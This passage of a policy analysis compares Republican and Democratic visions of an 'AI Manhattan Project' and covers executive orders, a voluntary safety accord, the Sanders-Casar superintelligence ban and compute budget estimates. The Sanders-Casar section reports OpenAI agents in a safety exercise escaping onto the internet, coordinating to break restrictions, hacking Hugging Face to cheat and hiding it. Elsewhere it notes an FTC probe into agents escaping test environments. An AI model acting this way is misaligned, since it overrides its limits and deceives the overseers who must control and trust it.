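The order does not settle who will own the Mission's inventions. Wright must "establish clear policies" for owning, licensing and selling them, including those from experiments that an AI system directed. The order suggests using cooperative research and development agreements, which are standard contracts between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. By law, a company with such an agreement can usually keep its own inventions and must have the option of an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed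 field, while the government keeps the right to use them. Collier also complained that researchers funded by the Mission have to supply data that industry partners can use for private business. By contrast, Congress barred private ownership of fissile material in 1946.

Much of the Mission's visible output in its first year was plans and equipment. The department published a list of 26 challenges in February 2026. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory is making a detailed computer model, or "digital twin", of its main fusion experiment. Argonne National Laboratory is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two AI supercomputers. Oak Ridge expected one new AI system, Lux, in 2026 and a larger machine, Discovery, only in 2028, so the Mission will not have all its planned computing power until well after the first deadlines. The best evidence of what the platform can do should be in the annual report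 due in November 2026, which must cover measurable scientific advances and prototypes. But that report goes to the president, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

### From light regulation to a voluntary accord

Genesis left open how the government should treat the companies that build the most capable models. At first, the administration left them alone as far as possible. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. This alarmed some federal officials, and the White House began to support some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

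Trump called off the first attempt, an order to set up government testing of advanced models, hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. Company executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, played a key part in persuading him. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to a later Fortune (2026) article.

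Trump signed a reduced version of the order on 2 June, after senior aides convinced him that the administration could not put off a framework forever, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The order asked companies to show the government their most advanced models 30 days before public release, down from 90 in the earlier draft, and participation was voluntary. It also told agencies to protect their own systems against attacks that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's opening lines, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attribute American leadership partly to the refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation".

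In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed an order that makes "super intelligence", or SI, the government's term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, points out that SI still means whatever federal law already defines as AI. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term. Kratsios had until 28 November to draft a new definition for Congress.

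The new term "super intelligence" makes it harder to tell what Republicans mean by a Manhattan Project. Researchers reserve the term for machines far more capable than human experts, but federal documents now also use it for ordinary software such as spam filters. A politician who promises that America will lead the world in super intelligence may mean either a crash programme to build machines that far surpass human experts or better software for the tax office.

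On the day of the renaming order, Trump also signed a one-page accord on AI safety with six technology leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls on frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and leaves room for later federal legislation. The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Trump called it "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

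Four months after helping to stop a testing order, Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then drafted it himself. Stan (2026) adds in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. The accord could still be useful, since independent audits could find real problems if companies commission them and publish the results. But it has no penalties or timetable, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment. Hammond's safety project would have relied on compulsion instead.

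### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a name that suggests a new branch of the armed services. It is a task force of four officials, whom Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads it;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
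- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said the Force would coordinate federal work to keep America ahead and protect the interests of all Americans, but he did not ask it to build anything. He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

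The Force has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot give companies orders or pay for a data centre. The Military Policy Committee that supervised Groves was also small, but it governed a programme with its own money, land and contracts. Any power the Force has comes from its members' other jobs, which can conflict with their work on the Force. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. He was therefore investigating two of the companies he was supposed to coordinate with, and he was present when both signed the accord.

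The Force appears to have held an initial meeting by mid-October. The conservative site RedState covered it in Christoph (2026), *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, under a headline about the need to "rein in AI" without weakening the American advantage. The job looked more like careful regulation than a race to build a machine, even to a sympathetic writer.

### Disagreements on the right

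Officials who want private leadership think the government can help most by staying out of the companies' way. Trump's December 2025 order on state laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), accuses the Biden administration of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". It seeks a federal law to override conflicting state rules on AI, and it set up a team at the Justice Department to challenge such rules in court. Private investment on the scale announced in Pittsburgh is good evidence that the industry does not need the government to finance its research. It is much weaker evidence that the companies will keep dangerous capabilities under control, and Mythos, an example of those capabilities, prompted the administration to act in June. Trump's own remarks about federal shareholdings in AI companies also fit badly with a hands-off policy.

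Defence hawks focus on competition with China and are more willing to have the government direct industry. Helberg, who had presented the USCC's plan for an AGI race, joined the administration in 2025 as a senior State Department official. He launched Pax Silica, an effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals with allied countries, but his appointment did not lead to an AGI programme. The hawks have disagreed with the White House mainly over exports. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the United States. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, criticised the decision. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had proposed making chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones, a milder version of the wartime priority ratings. The Senate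 included this in its defence bill that autumn, but the final law left it out.

Both sides say they want to beat China. Sacks argued that selling American chips abroad keeps other countries dependent on American technology. The hawks answer that each advanced chip sold to China helps a rival train its own models. The Manhattan Project's leaders would very likely have refused to sell enriched uranium to Germany, so if computing power is the scarce resource in the AI race, as uranium was in 1942, the hawks are closer to that project's logic.

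The Pentagon has also tried to control how companies' models are used. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Michael, now a member of the Force, had been one of the Pentagon's main negotiators. Hegseth wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's existing models and did not propose to direct the company's research. Still, this was the closest the administration has come to the compulsion that a government-run project would involve.

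Populists distrust the companies more than they fear losing to China. In 2025, Republican leaders tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri both opposed the measure, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Bannon later signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He used "superintelligence" as researchers do, a year before Trump applied the word to the entire field of AI.

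Hawley has concentrated on harm to workers and children. He and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to ban AI companions for minors and another to require companies to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing. The second bill would give Wright's department the power to compel the same companies it seeks as partners in Genesis.

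## What do Democrats mean by it, and where do the parties differ?

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has made the fullest Democratic case for an AI Manhattan Project. She wants more public money for research, more scientific talent and a body to write the rules, while private companies keep doing most of the inventing. Her party is divided over the race with China that the phrase implies. A few Democrats sound much like Chris Wright, while the party's left wing wants to stop the race and ban superintelligence.

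### Slotkin's speech

Slotkin is a former CIA analyst who also worked at the Pentagon and in the White House under presidents of both parties. In a speech on 5 September 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, she set three priorities for the next fifty years: treating economic security as national security, winning the technology race with China, which includes AI, and protecting Americans from attacks at home (Slotkin 2025, *CFR Speech*).

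She had just visited Los Alamos, and thought AI raised the same questions as nuclear weapons had: how people should use it, who should use it and under what rules. But she thought AI was different because it could become smarter than the people who design it, and because private companies create and control almost all of it.

Slotkin said the country had won its last such race by setting up the Manhattan Project. She credited the "brightest minds of a generation", many of them immigrants, and added that "research funding exploded". Her account is accurate. Enrico Fermi, who had left fascist Italy, led the team that built the first reactor, and Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos. But she left out the Army's command, the secrecy and the government's ownership of the bomb.

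She then turned to the Atomic Energy Commission, which matters more to her argument than the wartime project does. In her account, government leaders on the Commission worked with the private sector to develop civilian nuclear energy and wrote rules that still govern nuclear power. This understates how much control the Commission had when Congress created it in 1946. It owned all the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. Private firms could own reactors only after Congress rewrote the law in 1954, and they needed a licence. The Commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating it, and critics thought it neglected safety as a result. Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. Anyone who wants a similar body for AI has to decide whether the office that pays for research should also judge whether the results are safe.

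Senator Slotkin asked for "the same level of ambition now, updated for the modern age" and said a healthy Congress would be "setting this up now". By "this" she could have meant a research programme, a regulator or both. She named no agency, budget or deadline, did not mention AGI, and did not say who would own the results. *Slotkin Lays Out New Vision for American National Security*, published by her office, calls the idea a "Manhattan Project-style approach" to winning the race but adds no detail.

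Her answers to questions afterwards, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Vision for America's National Security*, make her position clearer. Discussing her proposal for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), the moderator, Nick Schifrin of PBS, asked whether the government would reduce innovation by picking winners. "We're not going back to the nuclear age", she replied, when the federal government controlled the big research money. She said most interesting technology now came from the private sector, and she wanted the government to be "additional to our great innovators, not at the expense of" them. Although the question was not about AI alone, her answer is hard to reconcile with a government-run project.

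The fund would invest in things that private investors find too slow or too risky, and her examples were rare earth minerals and the ingredients of medicines. She also wanted the Pentagon to have five-year budgets so that it could make longer-term investments. The USCC requested multiyear contracts for AGI for a similar reason. When a start-up founder asked whether America needed a "Manhattan plan" to rebuild its industry, she told him he was "a hundred percent" right and talked about Michigan's manufacturers. By then the comparison covered factories as well as AI, the kind of loose use Wellerstein complained about.

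Slotkin was more specific about how the armed forces should adopt new technology. She said China could get a weapon from an idea to its soldiers in five years, while the United States needed twelve. She proposed starting with commercial products wherever possible and adapting them, which would let the Pentagon buy from private companies more quickly.

### Limits on the Pentagon

In March 2026 Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to Senator Slotkin's office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), it would bar the Pentagon from three uses of AI:

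- firing autonomous weapons to kill without a human's authorisation;
- mass surveillance of Americans;
- launching or detonating nuclear weapons.

The first two are close to the uses Anthropic had refused to allow a month earlier. Under Slotkin's bill, Congress would set the limits, and they would apply to the Pentagon no matter which company's model it bought. The bill does not restrict how powerful a model a company may build.

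Slotkin introduced it by saying "we must win the AI race against China". This is consistent with the speech, since armed forces can adopt AI quickly and still keep it away from nuclear launch decisions. She wants limits in place before the military depends on AI, whereas in the 1940s Congress wrote its law on atomic weapons a year after the United States had used them.

By December 2026 she was also more specific about what Congress should set up, calling in a short post for a joint committee of both chambers with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry" (Slotkin, 2026). The proposal again borrows from the post-war settlement, in which Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in the 1940s. A committee cannot pass laws alone, but that one could write bills and send them to both chambers, which joint committees seldom can.

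### Public investment before Trump returned

Slotkin gave no figure for research spending, but Democrats had already helped write plans that did. In May 2024, two Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a roadmap for AI policy. It called for federal spending on non-military AI research and development to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a target taken from an earlier national commission on AI. Each year's spending would have roughly equaled the cost of the entire Manhattan Project in 2024 prices, but Congress never provided the money.

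Joe Biden's Department of Energy made a narrower proposal that July, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The national laboratories would prepare their scientific data for AI, build larger computers, train models for science and national security, and study how to make AI safe. Joe Manchin, who had recently left the Democratic Party, and the Republican Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorise $2.4 billion a year for five years. The bill did not become law, but the Genesis Mission, the Republican programme that comes closest to a Manhattan Project, took much of its design from FASST.

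On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites where private developers could build large AI data centres. The developers had to pay the full cost and bring enough new clean power to match what they used. Trump revoked the order in July 2025. His administration kept the idea of offering federal land but dropped the clean-power condition.

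All three plans left companies free to choose their own research. The USCC's proposal to race to AGI came from Kuiken, Schumer's former adviser. But the Commission is bipartisan, so the proposal is weak evidence of what Democrats as a party wanted.

### Democrats who want to win the race

Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania also compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, in a video appearance at a Pittsburgh summit in September 2026, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Fetterman compares AI race to Manhattan Project* (2026). His record suggests that he means something close to what Wright means, and both use the phrase "energy dominance". When Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, restricted data centre development, Fetterman responded that "AI supremacy and energy dominance" underpinned national security, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman rejects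 data center and AI ‘doomsdaying’ after Shapiro executive order*.

Fetterman knows that this separates him from his party. In August he endorsed a post by Trump that attacked the backlash against data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *John Fetterman backs Donald Trump on data centers* (2026) quotes him saying that nothing was "more damaging to a Democrat than agreeing with Trump AND data centers".

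Other Democrats share his worry about China without going as far. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that halting data centre construction until Congress had written rules would be "idiocy", because China would move faster, the Latin Times reported. He was responding to a bill from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. Their bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the economy and democracy. Most legislators in both parties rejected the moratorium, according to PBS.

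### The bill to ban superintelligence

Six months later Sanders went further, announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

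The ban's reach depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar apply the ban to any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that matches people is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and "a broad range" is a lower bar than all or nearly all mental tasks. Read literally, the words might describe the best models already on sale. But Cappelletti (2026), who received the bill before other reporters, described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Whether the bill would outlaw what the USCC asked Congress to fund depends on whether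 it covers systems that match people or only systems that exceed them.

The bill would require a company to submit its plans to the department before developing an advanced system and to get final approval before releasing it to the public. Officials would monitor the system throughout and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, modifying their own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a developer built a superintelligence anyway, the department would oversee its destruction.

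People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. The sponsors' summary does not explain how the corporate penalty would work.

Sanders and Casar based their case partly on an incident in July 2026. During a safety exercise, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Senator Sanders's office. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide that they were cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban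 on superintelligent AI* (2026). The incident is good evidence that a leading company could lose control of its systems without knowing it. It also shows how broad the list of precursors is, because if hiding a cheat counts as deceiving humans, a company was already running systems with a trait the legislation would ban.

The sponsors also pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Casar said that no other industry could rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

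Casar acknowledged another objection, that a compulsory domestic pause makes little sense without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked for a more limited agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

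The left rejects the Manhattan Project's goal but not the state power that came with it. Sanders and Casar would give officials more authority over private AI research than Slotkin, Wright or the Genesis order would. The nearest historical model is again the 1946 law, which restricted private laboratories' work with dangerous material. A separate Sanders bill, described in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), would have the public own half of the largest AI companies. Neither bill sets up a government laboratory to build advanced AI.

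The ban had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump can veto it. Democrats such as Fetterman and Warner have also opposed much smaller interruptions.

### Comparing the parties

The table sets the administration beside Democrats who want AI rules without a ban, and beside the sponsors of the ban.

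| | Trump administration | Slotkin and like-minded Democrats | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Beat China and speed up science | Beat China, with limits on dangerous uses | Prevent superintelligence everywhere |
| Companies | Lead the research as partners | Lead the research and answer for harm | Need approval to build and release advanced AI |
| Rules | Mostly voluntary | Mandatory independent testing | A ban, a pause, then federal approval |
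| Talent | A high fee for many skilled foreign workers | Praise for immigrant scientists | No position in the bill's summary |
| Energy | Faster permits, nuclear power and fossil fuels | Clean power under Biden; local limits in some states | No new data centres until Congress acts |

The purposes in the first two columns differ mainly in tone. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, spoke of an "existential race with Communist China" in July 2026, according to his office's *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership* (2026). Slotkin's language is more measured, but she wants to win the same race. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (April 2026) found that legislators of both parties used the race to justify very different policies. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, invoked it to support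 a bill that would let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr of Kentucky, another Republican, used it to argue for coal. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited an "overwhelming consensus that America must lead" to attack Trump for letting China buy some AI chips.

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that politicians use the story of a race to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their merits. Even if Guthrie, Barr and Meeks are all right about China, that alone would not justify any of their policies. Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, complained at a hearing that "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?"

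Meeks disagrees with the White House on chips and has a bill to restrict sales of the most advanced ones to China. Republicans such as Moolenaar and Banks have also opposed the administration's approach, so the issue does not separate the parties well. In early 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill requiring certain chips to have a mechanism that verifies their location, and its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race".

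The mainstream of both parties would leave research to private companies, so they differ mainly over what conditions to place on those companies. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the new Senate majority, wants to hold developers liable for the risks they create. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reports that he also wants tighter export controls and closer oversight of how the industry finances itself. Republicans talk more about freeing companies from government, but a Republican defense secretary threatened to compel one. A Democratic senator then tried to limit what the Pentagon could do with AI.

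The clearest documented disagreement is over rules. Trump's accord and his June 2026 order both rely on companies volunteering, whereas Van Hollen would make independent evaluation mandatory. In a letter released on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado named AI safety as one of three Democratic priorities and asked the party to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. Unlike Slotkin's speech fourteen months earlier, the letter does not mention China.

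A new majority may not agree on these plans. Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico have suggested a Senate select committee, while Slotkin and Van Hollen prefer a joint one. Not all Republicans favour voluntary rules, and Josh Hawley is closer to Van Hollen than to Trump on this question. His bill would make testing compulsory, give the Energy Department 90 days to start, and fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

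The parties' difference over foreign talent is partly documented. Two weeks after Slotkin praised the Manhattan Project's immigrants, Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee would be an obstacle to recruiting the world's best researchers for an AI project. But Slotkin was making a point about history, and her speech proposed no change to immigration law.

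The parties differ on energy in practice as well as in tone, and each is also divided internally. Wright wants more power for AI from nearly any source that runs around the clock, while Biden tied his offer of land to clean power. In 2026 New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a moratorium on data centres, and Shapiro restricted them in Pennsylvania. Fetterman sides with Trump against both governors. On the right, Axios reported that Steve Bannon has joined Sanders in opposing data centres. Wright's Manhattan Project is mainly about electricity for AI, which Slotkin did not discuss in her speech.

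Voters may have influenced politicians on this more than any argument about China did. Dan Cassino, who directs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call before the midterms that people of both parties blamed data centres for rising energy prices. He thought talk of a race might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans, but noted that most voters had not accepted higher prices in exchange for national security in the war with Iran. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, 20% of registered voters expected Republicans to handle AI well and 19% expected Democrats to, while 33% thought neither party would.

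## How large would a government-run project be, and how could it be set up?

A government-run AI project that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project would cost about $130 billion a year in 2026. Companies already spend roughly eight times that on AI, so the government would gain more by taking control of their chips than by buying its own. But it has little legal power to take control of them unless Congress passes a new law.

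### The annual budget

The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US output in its peak year. Apollo's share depends on what one counts: *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts it at about 0.4% too, while *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses 0.8%, which includes everything NASA spent at the height of the moon programme. Berg and Ho wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models.

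Berg and Ho's dollar figures imply a US economy of about $30.5 trillion in 2025. Adding 5% for a year of growth and inflation gives about $32 trillion for 2026. A project with the Manhattan Project's share would cost $128 billion a year, and one with NASA's share $256 billion. The 5% guess makes little difference, since another $1 trillion of output would add only $4 billion to the smaller budget.

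Private AI capital spending, mostly on data centres and their chips, is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The Manhattan-size budget would be about an eighth of that, and the NASA-size budget about a quarter. However, some of the private spending goes to data centres abroad, and most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

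A few years ago, people expected a government project to have far more resources than private firms. Levin and Maas took a Manhattan-scale effort to mean 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which was effectively beyond the means of private firms. They had in mind about $80 billion a year, when no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion. To outspend the whole industry tenfold today, the government would need $10 trillion a year, nearly a third of the US economy.

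### Chips, power and training compute

Berg and Ho imagined a project that the US government starts, that brings private AI resources together, and that spends a Manhattan-size or Apollo-size share of output on compute. They then worked out how large a single training run it could carry out. Their unit for chips is the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. They assumed that:

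- the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware;
- a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in the first year, or one H100 for about $45,000;
- a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year;
- the training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds;
- the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, and using 8-bit numbers doubles that speed.

Multiplying these together gives the size of the run:

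0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The sum in brackets adds up three years of purchases, each buying 30% more than the last. If the 30% trend has held, a project that started in January 2027 would begin with chips two years better than Berg and Ho's. The table includes that improvement and uses the 2026 budgets. Its power estimates start with Berg and Ho's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, add 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assume that chips have become 40% more energy-efficient each year since 2023.

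| | Manhattan share (0.4%) | NASA's peak share (0.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per year | $128 billion | $256 billion |
| Spending on hardware, 2027 to 2029 | $307 billion | $614 billion |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 15 million | 30 million |
| Electrical power | 4 gigawatts | 8 gigawatts |
| Training run of 100 days | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The larger run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, but it could not begin until the project had installed its last chips, around the end of 2029. Epoch had earlier examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold each year and reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. If private companies sustain that growth, the Manhattan-size budget would at best keep pace with them.

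Berg and Ho got a faster result because their project also takes over chips that companies have bought or will buy. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States in mid-2025 at $99 billion and projected another $230 billion a year, for a total of 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They calculated that those chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although their own assumptions about speed and precision give a little under 2 × 10²⁹, close to their headline figure. They estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

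Berg and Ho's count of chips now looks low. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, and investment has since risen well above what Berg and Ho projected. Epoch estimates OpenAI's share at about 1.7 million, based on the power capacity the company disclosed. A project that pooled only the frontier companies' chips would miss most of the supply, which cloud companies and other businesses hold.

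The power estimate is probably also too low. It is 7.4 gigawatts for 27 million H100-equivalents, which is more than New York City uses on average. The figure seems to be based on the assumption that a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed draws only 40% of its full power, when in practice it draws much more. Without that assumption, the same project would need about 18 gigawatts.

Berg and Ho thought power would not hold the project back for long. Developers were planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could give the project's orders priority. This is plausible for the gas turbines, but a data centre also needs a site, transformers and a building. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Meta expects its Hyperion site of more than 1.5 gigawatts to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after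 work began. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, but that was a much smaller job.

### Could money and staff solve the rest?

A larger training run helps only if compute is what AI research lacks. Levin and Maas argued that a crash programme makes sense once a field reaches a "runway", meaning that researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and engineers can finish the work given enough money. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its output on nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to fund. By 1942 physicists had broken the job into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that separate teams could work on at the same time.

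Levin and Maas saw three possibilities for AGI. The field might still be approaching the runway, which they thought most likely in 2020, or it might already be there without most people realising. There might also be no runway, if AGI depended on one last discovery that money could not speed up. A government can easily misjudge which of these is true. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on what Levin and Maas consider an early attempt at AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it.

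To tell which case applies, they suggested six signs: a list of sub-problems that add up to AGI, a known relation between spending and results, a heavier reliance on equipment than on rare talent, several approaches that teams can try in parallel, quick feedback from experiments, and the behaviour of companies and governments. Three of these are now clearly present. AI research depends heavily on chips and data centres, the leading companies are trying different technical approaches, and the companies' behaviour has changed. In 2020 Levin and Maas took the lack of large investments as evidence that nobody in Silicon Valley thought AGI was close. By the same reasoning, investment of nearly $1 trillion a year is evidence that many investors think spending brings results.

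Two signs are partly present. The scaling laws relate compute to how well a model predicts text, but there is no formula for how much compute AGI would need. Feedback is fast when a computer can check a model's answer, as it can with software or a mathematical proof. It is slower for the largest models, since a training run can take months and developers usually do smaller trial runs first. Berg and Ho think such steps help explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected.

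The list of sub-problems is the weakest sign. Levin and Maas wanted a goal as clear as detonating a bomb or landing on the moon, but the USCC's definition of AGI did not provide one.

On balance, AI now meets most of the test, and a well-funded project would very probably produce more capable systems, but that does not mean the government has to run it. Levin and Maas imagined a government project shortening a wait of more than a decade to between three and a half and eight years. If AI is at that stage, private companies are already pursuing it with more money than the project would have, so there may be much less time to save. On these numbers, the best argument for a federal project is that it could combine chips and researchers that are now divided among competing companies.

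### Contracts and security conditions

A contract is the least coercive way to do this. The government could pay a company to train a model to federal specifications and take ownership of the model, as Groves did with his contractors' work. But the company can refuse, and a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors has little need for federal money. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Per year, that is less than a thousandth of the Manhattan-size budget. The Pentagon got help with using AI across the department but no say over Anthropic's research.

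Security rules give officials more control. A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance, and the government decides who may see secret material. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In a larger project, the same rules could determine where researchers worked, how they stored model weights and which foreign citizens could take part. A company can avoid most of these rules by giving up government work. Officials can also exclude a supplier they consider a security risk.

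### The Defense Production Act

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts of the Defense Production Act. Title I covers priority orders and the allocation of scarce goods, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII includes voluntary agreements between companies.

Agencies routinely use priority orders, including those with a DX rating. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls this power well established but is much less sure about two others in the same section of the law. One lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract. The other lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence.

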